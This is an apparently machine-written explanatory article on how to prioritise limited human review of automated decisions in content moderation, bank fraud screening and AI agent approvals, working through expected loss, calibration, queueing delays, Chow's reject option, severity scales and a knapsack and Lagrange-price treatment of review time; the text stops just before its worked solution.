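# Allocating scarce human reviewers across automated decisions whose errors differ in severity

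## Automated decisions and the shortage of human reviewers

In human review of automated decisions, people check some of the decisions that software makes. Social platforms, banks and companies that run AI systems all rely on it, but their software decides far more cases than their staff can check, so they have to choose which cases a person sees. The choice matters because some errors are more severe than others. Leaving a threat of violence up for a day, for example, is worse than leaving up a spam comment for as long. Work on the problem uses statistics to estimate the chance that the software is wrong, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study what happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them.

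The *automated decision* on a case is the one that takes effect if no human looks at it.

### Three settings

On a social platform, each case is a post that a classifier leaves up or takes down, and some posts go to a person. A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to estimate how likely a post is to break the rules. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe this process at Facebook, their employer, in *QUEST*. Each user report or classifier flag creates a review task, so one post can produce several tasks, and a task takes a reviewer from a few seconds to many minutes. People still review posts because the text alone is often not enough to tell whether a post breaks the rules. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and machines, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) cite irony, rules that change often and posts about events that happened elsewhere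 as reasons.

At a bank, each case is a payment. Software scores it for fraud and either allows or blocks it. Some payments raise an alert, and an analyst then checks the account's history or calls the customer. The possible loss varies enormously between payments, and the bank can judge it largely from the amount.

The newest setting is an AI system whose answers or actions may need a person's approval. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, on its own) may take more steps than its user could read. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety from a meeting in Singapore, conclude that people cannot approve every action and that approval points should depend on the action's risk and reversibility. They cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for asking a person: high-stakes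 decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. They also report that Microsoft, in a reply to a US government consultation, argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human. They cite a warning from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity that users who face too many prompts start to approve them without looking.

### How scarce reviewers are

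In December 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that about 15,000 reviewers did about 2 million reviews a day. Even if every reviewer worked every day, each would have to complete about 133 reviews per eight-hour shift, or roughly one every three and a half minutes.

More recent staff figures come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their user and moderator numbers twice a year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's human moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its August 2026 report, although the later figure was 64 higher than the one six months before. TikTok now has one moderator for about 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It removed roughly 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. Social Media Today also reported that Meta's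 EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report.

The same law requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content, and the European Commission publishes the totals. In the 180 days to about the start of September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements, or 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Some of the rest were partly automated, so software had a role in more than 43% of decisions. The 43% is also an average across very different businesses, including marketplaces that remove prohibited products. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 study of 439 million statements from eight of the largest platforms, found that the vast majority of decisions on those platforms took effect automatically.

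Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Axios, reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta plans for AI to handle more than 90% of review requests for some content types by the end of the year, which is a weaker claim than the 90% of staff in Hutchinson's headline.

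Meta argues, roughly, that having fewer reviewers matters little because its software makes few enough mistakes. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), employees told the Guardian that layoffs had shrunk some teams by half or two-thirds and that the tools handle nuance badly, especially outside English. Both accounts could be true, because an average that counts all mistakes equally can fall while severe mistakes become more common, and Meta's 13% figure comes without a breakdown by severity.

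### Errors, expected loss and calibration

Software that looks for something harmful can err in two ways. A *false positive* is a harmless case that it treats as harmful, and a *false negative* is a harmful case that it lets through.

| Setting | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Takes down a post that broke no rule | Leaves a threat or a scam up |
| Bank | Blocks a genuine payment | Lets a fraudulent payment go |
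| AI system | Refuses a harmless request or action | Returns a dangerous answer, or deletes the wrong files |

Even a small error rate produces many errors on a large platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, a rate well below that ceiling would still mean tens of millions of wrongful removals in three months. For false negatives, Meta publishes *prevalence*, the share of content views that fall on violating content. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.15% to 0.16% in the latest period. These rates can't be combined into a single error rate because the first is a share of pieces of content and the second is a share of views.

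Contested decisions are wrong far more often than others, because users contest the ones they think are wrong. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases about major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

To compare errors an operator needs a common scale. The *severity* of a case, *s*, is the loss that follows if the automated decision is wrong. If *p* is the probability that it is wrong, the *expected loss* is the product of the two:

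expected loss = *p* × *s*

Suppose a bank's software approves a $40 payment that has a 15% chance of being fraudulent and a $9,000 payment that has a 2% chance. If fraud costs the bank the whole amount, the expected losses are 0.15 × 40 = $6 and 0.02 × 9,000 = $180. The software's decision on the small payment is much more likely to be wrong, but the expected loss on the large one is thirty times as high.

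The expected loss is accurate only if the probability used to calculate it is accurate. A probability is *calibrated* if it matches how often errors occur, so that 2% of the cases given a 2% chance of error are in fact errors. Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't calibrated. If 6% of the payments with a score of 2% are fraudulent, the expected loss on the $9,000 payment is $540 rather than $180.

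A classifier can be calibrated over all cases together but miscalibrated within each kind. Suppose a platform's classifier leaves up 1,000 possible scams and 1,000 possible spam posts, and gives each decision a 10% chance of error. If 150 of the scam decisions and 50 of the spam decisions are wrong, the pooled error rate is exactly 10% and the classifier passes the test. But if the severity is 200 for a missed scam and 10 for missed spam, the expected loss per possible scam is 30, compared with 20 based on the classifier's score, and the expected loss per possible spam post is 0.5, compared with 1. The platform would send too few possible scams to its reviewers. When severities differ, the operator has to check calibration separately for each kind of case.

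### Queues

Cases that wait for a person form a queue. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the number of cases that join it per hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the number that the reviewers can finish per hour. *Utilisation* is the share of their available time that reviewers spend on cases. In a simple queue where the reviewers keep up, it equals λ/μ. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows until the operator adds reviewers or drops cases.

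Cases wait even when the arrival rate λ is below reviewing capacity, because they arrive in bunches and some take long to review. In the simplest textbook model, cases arrive at random moments, one reviewer handles them at an average rate μ, and handling times follow an exponential distribution. The average time from arrival to finished review is then 1/(μ − λ). If the reviewer can finish 20 cases an hour, this average is half an hour with 18 arrivals an hour, one hour with 19, and five hours with 19.8, so a 10 percent increase in arrivals from 18 to 19.8 makes it ten times as long.

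Makhijani and colleagues found a similar jump using a simulator that runs on historical data from Facebook's review system. In one small example, they moved a queue of posts to a review centre in Texas. Reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours while the work rose 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, raising utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time to a decision rose sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. This simulates only one reassignment, so it is better evidence of how steeply delays rise than of how long posts really wait.

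The textbook results also assume that the rates stay constant over time and that arrivals roughly match processing capacity. According to Makhijani and colleagues, neither assumption holds at Facebook.

### Classification, admission and scheduling

Whether a person catches an error depends on three choices, which an operator can get right or wrong separately.

*Classification* is the software's decision. The software should choose the option with the lower expected loss, and the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose wrongly blocking the $9,000 payment would cost $500, because it might be the deposit on a house. Blocking then has an expected loss of 0.98 × $500 = $490, compared with $180 for letting the payment through. The software therefore lets it through, which leaves an expected loss of $180 if no analyst reviews it.

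*Admission* is the decision whether to put a case in the review queue when it arrives. At Facebook, a user's report or a classifier's flag is enough to create a review task. A rule that admits more cases catches more errors but raises λ, so other cases wait longer. It can also fill the queue with cases that least need review. Meta says its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on content that users had reported, much of which was low in severity or clearly within the rules.

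*Scheduling* is the choice of which waiting case a free reviewer takes next. Meta says it orders cases by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to violate the rules, but it gives no formula for combining these factors. Scheduling can use information that did not exist at admission, since a post with ten views on arrival may have a hundred thousand an hour later. The automated decision usually stands while a case waits, so a scam that was left up keeps reaching victims.

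Much of the research addresses only part of this problem. Punzi and colleagues distinguish human oversight, in which a person accepts or rejects the machine's predictions, from "learning to abstain", in which another program assigns each case to either the machine or a person. Handing a case to a person, called *deferral*, ties classification to admission. But in the survey's basic description the person is always available, so no queue forms and no scheduling is needed.

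### Chow's reject option

Work on deferral starts from a rule by C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he let the machine decline to answer, or "reject" the case, instead of guessing.

Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection a fixed fee *d* between 0 and 1. For a case *x*, the machine's best guess is the class *k* with the highest probability P(*k* | *x*). The chance that this guess is wrong, and so the expected loss from guessing, is 1 − max P(*k* | *x*). Rejecting costs *d* whatever the case. The machine should therefore abstain exactly when

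1 − max P(*k* | *x*) > *d*

With two classes, fraud and no fraud, and a fee *d* of 0.1, the rule abstains when the probability of fraud is between 10% and 90%. With a fee of 0.5 or more it never abstains, since the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that abstains on the same share of cases makes fewer errors. Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to infer the fee from the machine's performance. Cases on the boundary have an error probability of *d*, so abstaining on a few more of them removes *d* errors per case.

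Chow's basic rule treats every error as equally severe. With a fee of 0.1, it sends the $40 payment to an analyst, because the 15% chance of error exceeds 10%, but it doesn't send the $9,000 payment. The operator can account for severity by stating the fee in money and sending a payment to an analyst when *p* × *s* exceeds that fee. At a fee of $5, roughly what a few minutes of an analyst's time might cost, both payments are reviewed.

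A fixed fee does not limit the number of reviews. If 1,000 payments a day pass the $5 test and the analysts have time for 200, the rule sends all 1,000 and gives no way to choose among them. When there are too few reviewers, the real cost of a review is the loss they could have prevented by spending the same time on another case. This *price of capacity* rises and falls with the workload.

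## What one review is worth

A bank whose analysts have time to review only 200 of 1,000 flagged payments should choose the 200 reviews that prevent the most loss. The *value of a review*, *v*, is the expected loss if the automated decision stands, minus the expected loss after a person reviews the case. It excludes the cost of the reviewer's time, which matters once cases compete for that time. It also excludes what the software can learn from the review, although Meta uses every reviewer decision to train its systems.

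### Reviews that do harm

A review's value can be negative, because the reviewer may overturn a correct decision. Suppose the bank's analysts stop 80% of the fraudulent payments they review but also block 5% of the genuine ones. For the $9,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud, catching fraud saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $9,000 = $144 on average. If the payment is genuine, blocking it costs $500, so the analysts' mistakes cost an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 = $24.50 and the review is worth $119.50. For the $40 payment with a 15% chance of fraud, catching fraud saves only $4.80 on average. If blocking a genuine payment of that size costs the bank $120, because some customers stop using the card, the analysts' mistakes cost 0.85 × 0.05 × $120 = $5.10. The review is then worth −$0.30, so the bank should not review that payment even if its analysts have nothing else to do.

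*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a general condition for software that reads fields from documents, such as the total on an invoice. Let *q* be the probability that the software read the field correctly, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that the field is wrong after a review. Reviewing then has a lower expected loss than accepting the field exactly when

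*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

Suppose *r* = 0.01 and a review costs $5. If an error in a field would cost $100, a person should check the field when *q* is below 94%. If an error would cost $10,000, the threshold rises to 98.95%, so no single confidence threshold suits both. Above 99%, a review doesn't pay at any severity, because reviewers leave more errors than the software made.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, ranked cases by the gap between human and machine error. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For each photograph, they compared how likely a doctor and their neural network each were to misjudge whether the patient needed a specialist. They treated the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct answer.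 Machine error minus human error is the value of a review if every mistake has a severity of 1.

Doctors were less likely than the network to make an error on only about 5% of the photographs, so for most of the rest, a single doctor's review either didn't help or made an error more likely. The best division of labour still had an error rate of about 3.5%, compared with 4% for the network alone and roughly 5.5% for doctors alone. Part of the gain came from sending doctors the photographs on which the network did badly. The rest came from using the time this freed to have several doctors grade the same difficult photograph.

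To rank new photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks to predict the errors of the doctors and of the diagnostic network. This worked less well than ranking by the true gaps, which suggests that better error prediction would have raised accuracy further. They also identified a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the diagnostic network made no errors. Reviewing these seems to have no value, whatever the severity of an error, unless the network makes errors that are too rare to appear in the small test set but harmful enough to matter. Raghu and colleagues also weighted missed patients and needless referrals equally in their error rates.

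### A simple formula and a running example

If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, a review has value only when the automated decision is wrong. The value is then the product of the error probability *p*, the severity *s* and the *correction rate* *c*, which is the share of wrong decisions of that kind that a review puts right:

*v* = *p* × *s* × *c*

Consider a hypothetical platform that receives four kinds of case. Its unit of loss is the harm from one wrong decision about spam.

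| Kind of case | Cases per hour | *p* | *s* | *c* | Minutes per review | Value per review, *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 100 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 40 | 0.15 | 8 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Misleading claims | 50 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Violent extremism | 10 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.90 | 6 | 3.6 |

A review of a harassment case prevents 0.15 × 8 × 0.70 = 0.84 units of loss on average. *v* leaves out the minutes a review takes, so the platform can't yet use the last column to decide how to divide its reviewers' time.

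The assumption that reviews add no errors is optimistic, particularly for violent extremism, where reviewers see 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. If they overturned 5% of the correct decisions, and each such mistake caused 8 units of harm, the value of a review would fall by 0.98 × 0.05 × 8 ≈ 0.39, from 3.6 to about 3.2, which would not change the ranking in this example.

Operators often know less about *c* than about *p*. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that people correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. Failed corrections still take review time. In a system that combines AI flags with ordinary review, a lower correction rate does more harm than the AI missing errors, because ordinary review can still find the errors it missed, but a flagged case gets no second check.

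The limited evidence suggests that *c* can be well below what reviewers believe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. The correction rate also depends on what the reviewer sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. A platform that shows reviewers its classifier's verdict may therefore lower *c* in cases where the verdict is wrong.

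### Uncertainty, error probability and severity

*Model uncertainty* is how uncertain the software's prediction is for a case. If *m* is the estimated probability that a post breaks a rule, a common measure is *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest at *m* = 0.5. Raghu and colleagues also tried this measure. It did better than doctors alone and the network alone, but by less than their error predictions did.

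Unlike uncertainty, the probability of error depends on what the software decided. Suppose a platform removes every post with at least a 10% chance of being violent extremism, because leaving one up does so much harm. A post with *m* = 0.10 and a post with *m* = 0.90 have the same uncertainty, *m*(1 − *m*) = 0.09. The platform removes both, but the removal has a 90% chance of being wrong for the first post and a 10% chance for the second.

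Two systems with similar overall error rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from the first system and 29.6% from the second. A likely reason is that the second system's confidence scores are better at identifying its errors.

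In the running example, ranking by error probability would put misleading claims first and violent extremism last, while ranking by value puts violent extremism first and misleading claims third.

Severity alone happens to give the right order in the table, but a better classifier could change that. If the error probability for violent extremism fell from 0.02 to 0.003, a review would be worth 0.003 × 200 × 0.90 = 0.54, less than for harassment or misleading claims. A platform that ranked by severity would still send violent extremism posts to reviewers first.

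Expected loss, *p* × *s*, comes closer to the value of a review but leaves out the chance that the reviewer corrects the error. Harassment and misleading claims both have an expected loss of 1.2, but a review is worth 0.84 for harassment and 0.72 for misleading claims, only because their correction rates differ.

### Do borderline cases deserve review first?

A popular rule, like Chow's, sends people the cases the software is least sure about. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set two thresholds on the classifier's score and send the cases in between to a person. In some regions of their derivations and simulations, widening the band between the thresholds adds review work but almost no accuracy.

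Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, work out when this rule is right. In their model each post has a level of harm, which is negative if the post is worth keeping. The software has only the distribution of harm among similar posts, while a reviewer learns the harm of the individual post. Without a review, the software keeps or removes the post, depending on whether the expected harm from keeping a bad post is lower than the expected benefit lost by removing a good one. A perfect reviewer prevents all of the expected loss that remains after that choice.

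Take two kinds of post, X and Y:

| | Kind X | Kind Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if kept | +0.5 or −0.5, with equal odds | +6 with probability 0.3, −4 with probability 0.7 |
| Mean cost | 0 | −1 |
| Expected loss from keeping | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Expected loss from removing | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Loss under the best automated choice | 0.25 | 1.8 |

Posts of kind X are exactly borderline because the average net harm of keeping them is zero. Posts of kind Y are on average worth keeping, so a rule that favours borderline cases sends X to the reviewers first. But a review of Y prevents 1.8 units of loss, more than seven times as much as a review of X. The software is wrong about X half the time, but those errors do little harm.

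The rule does work if costs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for every kind of post. With a standard deviation of 1, the best automated choice loses about 0.40 on posts with a mean cost of 0 and 0.08 on posts with a mean of −1. If the posts with a mean of −1 instead have a standard deviation of 5, the loss on them is about 1.53, and reviewers should see them first. Lykouris and Weng point out that two-threshold rules in existing content moderation use only the mean. Equal spread is a poor assumption when severities range from 1 to 200, as in the running example.

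### Ranking by value against ranking by risk

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of ordering a queue on 720 answers of the kind an AI assistant might give. They built the answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and one of scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and each of the others contained one of five types of planted error, such as a wrong number, a reversed direction or a conclusion the evidence did not support.

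The risk-only ranking sorted answers by the estimated risk that each was wrong. The value ranking multiplied the same estimate by the ease of correcting the error and by the error's impact, then divided by the cost of a review, which was the same for every answer. This is the same formula as *p* × *s* × *c*, in different notation. Park and colleagues set the ease and impact factors by hand for each type of error. For instance, a wrong number had an ease of 1.00 and an impact of 1, while an unsupported conclusion had an ease of 0.20 and an impact of 3.

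With reviews for 20% of the answers, or 144 of them, even a perfect ranking would miss 60% of the 360 wrong ones. The risk-only ranking missed 60.5% and the value ranking 60.0%, so they found almost equally many errors. But the value ranking selected about 102 errors that fixed rules could repair from the evidence, compared with about 43 for the risk-only ranking. The gap after repair appeared at every budget:

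| Share of answers reviewed | Wrong answers left after repair, risk-only | Wrong answers left after repair, by value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Another ranking sorted the wrong answers by impact, using perfect information about which answers were wrong but not about whether anyone could fix them. At the 20% budget, it left 97.7% of the wrong answers uncorrected.

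Under the value ranking, the impact-weighted share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%, because the gravest errors in the benchmark were among the hardest to repair. The ranking missed only 6.7% of the wrong numbers, but it missed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The formula does prescribe skipping such answers when *c* is low. Whether that is sensible depends on what reviewers can do with an answer they can't repair. Withholding it would still prevent the harm, but the benchmark's scoring doesn't count that.

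No human reviewed anything in this experiment. The type of error determined the hand-set ease of correction and largely determined whether a repair counted as possible. When Park and colleagues added 0.2 to the two scores that make up the ease of correction, the advantage disappeared (88.8% left after repair, compared with 88.1% for risk-only). With random changes of up to 0.3, the advantage survived in 84.3% of trials. The experiment is good evidence that two queues can catch equally many errors but differ greatly in the harm they prevent, though the size of the gain is specific to the benchmark.

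### Where severity gets its numbers

The simplest severity scale is a single ratio of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the software should remove a post when 9 × *m* exceeds 1 − *m*, which means when *m* is above 0.10. A post it leaves up then has a severity of 9, and a post it removes has a severity of 1. The ratio depends on what the platform does to a post. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) asked lay raters what platforms should do about potentially misleading articles. The raters treated removal as the most severe action, followed by reducing an article's reach and then adding information to it. Wrongly labeling a post should therefore have a lower severity than wrongly deleting it.

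Some cases include a figure for the harm an error would do, such as the amount lost if a fraudulent payment is approved. The payment amount is a poor guide to the harm from blocking a genuine payment, which depends on what the customer needed the money for.

Posts have no price, so platforms use tables that give each category of violation a single number. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists dimensions of severity that include intent, agency, scale, urgency and the vulnerability of the people affected. Two posts in the same category can differ on all of them. *The Body as Status* (2026), a study of fitness videos on TikTok, found that videos about exercise and the body had the lowest average harm ratings, about 2.5 on a scale where anything above 3.5 was highly harmful. But some videos in these categories were rated highly harmful,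 and a table that scores only by category would put them at the back of the review queue.

A table also fails if the software puts a post in the wrong row. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that, in validation of its AI labels, strict agreement on the main subcategory of harm was only 29%, rising to 54% when a match with a secondary subcategory also counted. Such mistakes do little damage between rows with similar severities, but they can affect which posts a person reviews if one row has a severity of 3 and the next 200.

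A post's exposure over time can matter as much as its category. Lykouris and Weng give each post a cost per period, which can be read as its views times the harm per view, and add it up over the post's lifetime. They assume for simplicity that this cost stays constant. Only future views count towards the value of a review, because a reviewer can't undo past ones. Removing a scam that a million people have seen prevents little harm if nobody will see it again.

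### Meta's integrity value

Meta's public description of its review queue contains no formula. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give one, as the objective of a learning system that Meta tested in the field. The *integrity value* of a post is

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta predicts the views from the histories of similar posts by similar users. It uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as when people share a post and bring it new viewers. A table gives each type of violation a non-negative severity, and posts that break no rule get zero. Before a review, the system can only estimate the severity, and a good estimate already combines *p* and *s* because it accounts for the chance that the severity is zero.

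The constant raises the priority of severe posts that few people will see. Suppose it is 1,000. A post with a severity of 200 and 50 expected views has an integrity value of 1,050 × 200 = 210,000, while spam with a severity of 1 and 100,000 expected views has a value of 101,000. Without the constant, the values would be 10,000 and 100,000, and the spam would be reviewed first. The constant adds only 1% to the spam's value. It can be read as harm that doesn't depend on the size of the audience, such as the harm from a threat that only its target reads. If Meta made the constant very large, severity would almost entirely determine the order of the queue.

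The formula has no correction rate, so a post that reviewers usually misjudge ranks as high as one they nearly always get right. It also measures only the benefit of taking down violating posts, so restoring a post that the software wrongly removed has no integrity value. A platform that cares about false positives needs a second term or a separate queue for appeals.

### Who sets the scale

Platforms could ask their users how severe each harm is, but the answers depend heavily on how they ask. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. For each type, participants entered any amount they chose for the poster's fine and for what Facebook should spend to remove the content at once. They also rated how upsetting the content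 was on a five-point scale.

In every country, the sums grew roughly exponentially from the mildest harm to the worst, by about 1.5% per rank in India and 3.1% in Vietnam. Among US participants, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as engagement abuse (clickbait and similar tricks) on the open scale, but only 1.88 times as high on the five-point scale.

That difference can reverse the order of a review queue. Suppose the software is wrong about 2% of possible exploitation images and 20% of possible clickbait, and reviewers correct every error. If clickbait has a severity of 1, reviewing a possible case is worth 0.20. Reviewing a possible exploitation image is worth 0.30 if exploitation has a severity of 15, but only about 0.04 if it has a severity of 1.88.

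Neither ratio is exact. To make answers comparable, Jiang and colleagues shifted each participant's lowest sum to zero and stretched the highest to a common maximum, which changes the ratios between harms. The five-point ratio would be about 2.5 if the points were numbered from 0 instead of 1. The survey measured how bad people think a harm is, and they may not know about harms that are hard to see. It still seems safe to conclude that a five-point scale compresses the worst harms, but the factor of 15 isn't reliable enough for an operator to copy into a severity table.

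Countries agreed fairly well about the most and least severe harms and disagreed about those in the middle. Their rankings of sexualised content about minors differed by up to 45 places out of 66, as did their rankings of depictions of self-injury. For 18 types of harm, the gap was at least 33 places. A platform that uses one global severity table therefore applies some countries' priorities to others.

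People exposed to the same harm also disagree about how severe it is. *Beyond Harassment* (2026) asked disabled users of social virtual reality to rate the harms they had experienced. Having to conceal a disability scored higher on average than mockery, which some participants said affected them only briefly. Ratings of effects such as dissociation varied widely. Users could also state the severity when they report a post, but ADL's *Hate Severity Report Option* warns that hateful groups could use this to flood the high-priority queue.

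Rare, severe categories are the most sensitive to these choices. In the running example, doubling the severity of violent extremism from 200 to 400 raises the value of a review from 3.6 to 7.2. The order of individual reviews stays the same because the category was already first. But its expected loss before review rises from 40 to 80 units an hour, which moves it from third place to first, ahead of misleading claims at 60 and harassment at 48. With the better classifier, whose error probability is 0.003, doubling the severity would also change the order of reviews, since the value of a review would rise from 0.54 to 1.08 and move the category from third place to first. Doubling the error probability would have the same effect, and the platform would struggle to estimate that probability because, at ten cases an hour, an error would occur only about once every 33 hours.

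An operator can check which parts of a ranking depend on disputed numbers. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, study AI systems that judge answers on several criteria, where changing the weights of the criteria can change the winner. They accept a verdict only if every permitted set of weights supports it. To apply this test to the running example, suppose the people who set the scale agree only that the severity is 6 to 10 for harassment, 2 to 4 for misleading claims and 100 to 400 for violent extremism, with spam fixed at 1. A review is then worth 0.63 to 1.05 for harassment, 0.48 to 0.96 for misleading claims and at least 1.8 for violent extremism. Violent extremism comes first and spam last on any permitted scale, but the order of harassment and misleading claims depends on which severities are chosen.

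The platform can settle that order by assuming narrower ranges, at some risk. When Pan and colleagues did the equivalent with a set of human ratings, they could decide an extra 2.5% of comparisons. The new verdicts contradicted the human raters 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that didn't need that assumption.

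## Dividing a fixed amount of review time

The value of a review doesn't account for how long the review takes. A reviewer needs six minutes for a violent extremism case and one minute for a spam case, and reviewer time is scarce. Suppose the platform in the running example has a little over three reviewers, who provide 200 minutes of review time an hour. Reviewing all 200 cases that arrive in an hour would take 780 minutes, so the platform can't do about three-quarters of the work.

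### The knapsack problem

For each case *i*, let *v*ᵢ be the value of a review, *t*ᵢ the minutes it takes, and *x*ᵢ a choice that equals 1 if a person reviews the case and 0 if nobody does. With *B* minutes available, the platform should choose the *x*ᵢ that

maximise Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *B*

Severity, error probability and correction rate are all included in *v*ᵢ. The formulation covers a single period, such as an hour, and assumes that the platform knows every case before it chooses, so it doesn't address choosing while cases are still arriving. It also treats reviewers as interchangeable, although some are better than others at certain cases.

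This is the 0-1 knapsack problem, named for the choice a hiker faces when packing a bag that can carry only so much weight. It is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly as the number of cases grows. For one hour of review, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. If every review takes a whole number of minutes, a computer can find the best value for each budget from 1 to *B* minutes using only the first case, then the first two, and so on. With 200 cases and 200 minutes, that takes 40,000 small calculations. But the result is only a list of cases, so the platform can't apply it to the next case that arrives or use it to tell what an extra reviewer would be worth.

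### The price of a minute

Suppose instead that the platform could use as many minutes as it liked but had to pay *w* units of loss for each minute beyond *B*, and got *w* back for each minute it left unused. (Textbooks usually write λ for this price, but λ already stands for the arrival rate here.) It would then maximise

Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *w*(Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *B*) = Σ (*v*ᵢ − *w* *t*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ + *w* *B*

This expression is the *Lagrangian* of the problem, and *w* is its *Lagrange multiplier*. The right-hand side shows why it helps. Each case now contributes a separate term, so the platform can decide about one case without looking at the others. Reviewing case *i* adds *v*ᵢ − *w* *t*ᵢ, which is worth doing when

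*v*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ ≥ *w*

The platform still has to find *w*. When *w* is zero, every case with a positive value passes the test, and fewer pass as *w* rises. The right *w* is the one at which the cases that pass take exactly *B* minutes to review.

When the multiplier is set so that the chosen reviews use exactly *B* minutes, no other selection within the budget prevents more loss. The chosen reviews maximize the Lagrangian, which is the loss prevented plus the multiplier times the unused minutes. Because the multiplier is never negative, any selection that fits into *B* minutes prevents at most as much loss as its Lagrangian. The chosen reviews leave no minutes unused, so the loss they prevent equals the largest Lagrangian, which no other selection within the budget can exceed.

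The multiplier *w* is the price of capacity, the loss that one more minute of reviewer time would prevent.

### When the price rule fails

The proof requires a price at which the passing cases exactly fill the budget, and there may be none when cases are few and long. Suppose a bank's analyst has 60 minutes left and three alerts. Reviewing alert A takes 40 minutes and prevents $480 of loss, or $12 a minute. Reviewing alert B or C takes 30 minutes and prevents $330, or $11 a minute. At a price between $11 and $12, only A passes, so the analyst prevents $480 of loss and sits idle for 20 minutes. At $11 or less, all three pass, and reviewing them would take 100 minutes. The best choice is to review B and C, which prevents $660 of loss, but no price selects that pair.

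Still, if the analyst works down the list in order of value per minute and stops at the first case that doesn't fit, the shortfall from the best selection is smaller than the value of that one case. This is because filling the remaining time with part of that case, for a proportional part of its value, would give a total at least as high as any selection of whole cases. In the example, the shortfall is $180 and the case that didn't fit is worth $330. A shortfall of this size matters for a bank with three alerts, but for reviewers who finish dozens or hundreds of short cases an hour, one case is a small fraction of the total.

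The rule is exact if reviewers can split cases. It is also exact if the cases come in large groups whose members have the same value and length, and the platform can review part of a group, as in the running example.

### Solving the running example

Sorting the four kinds of case by value per minute gives the following plan:

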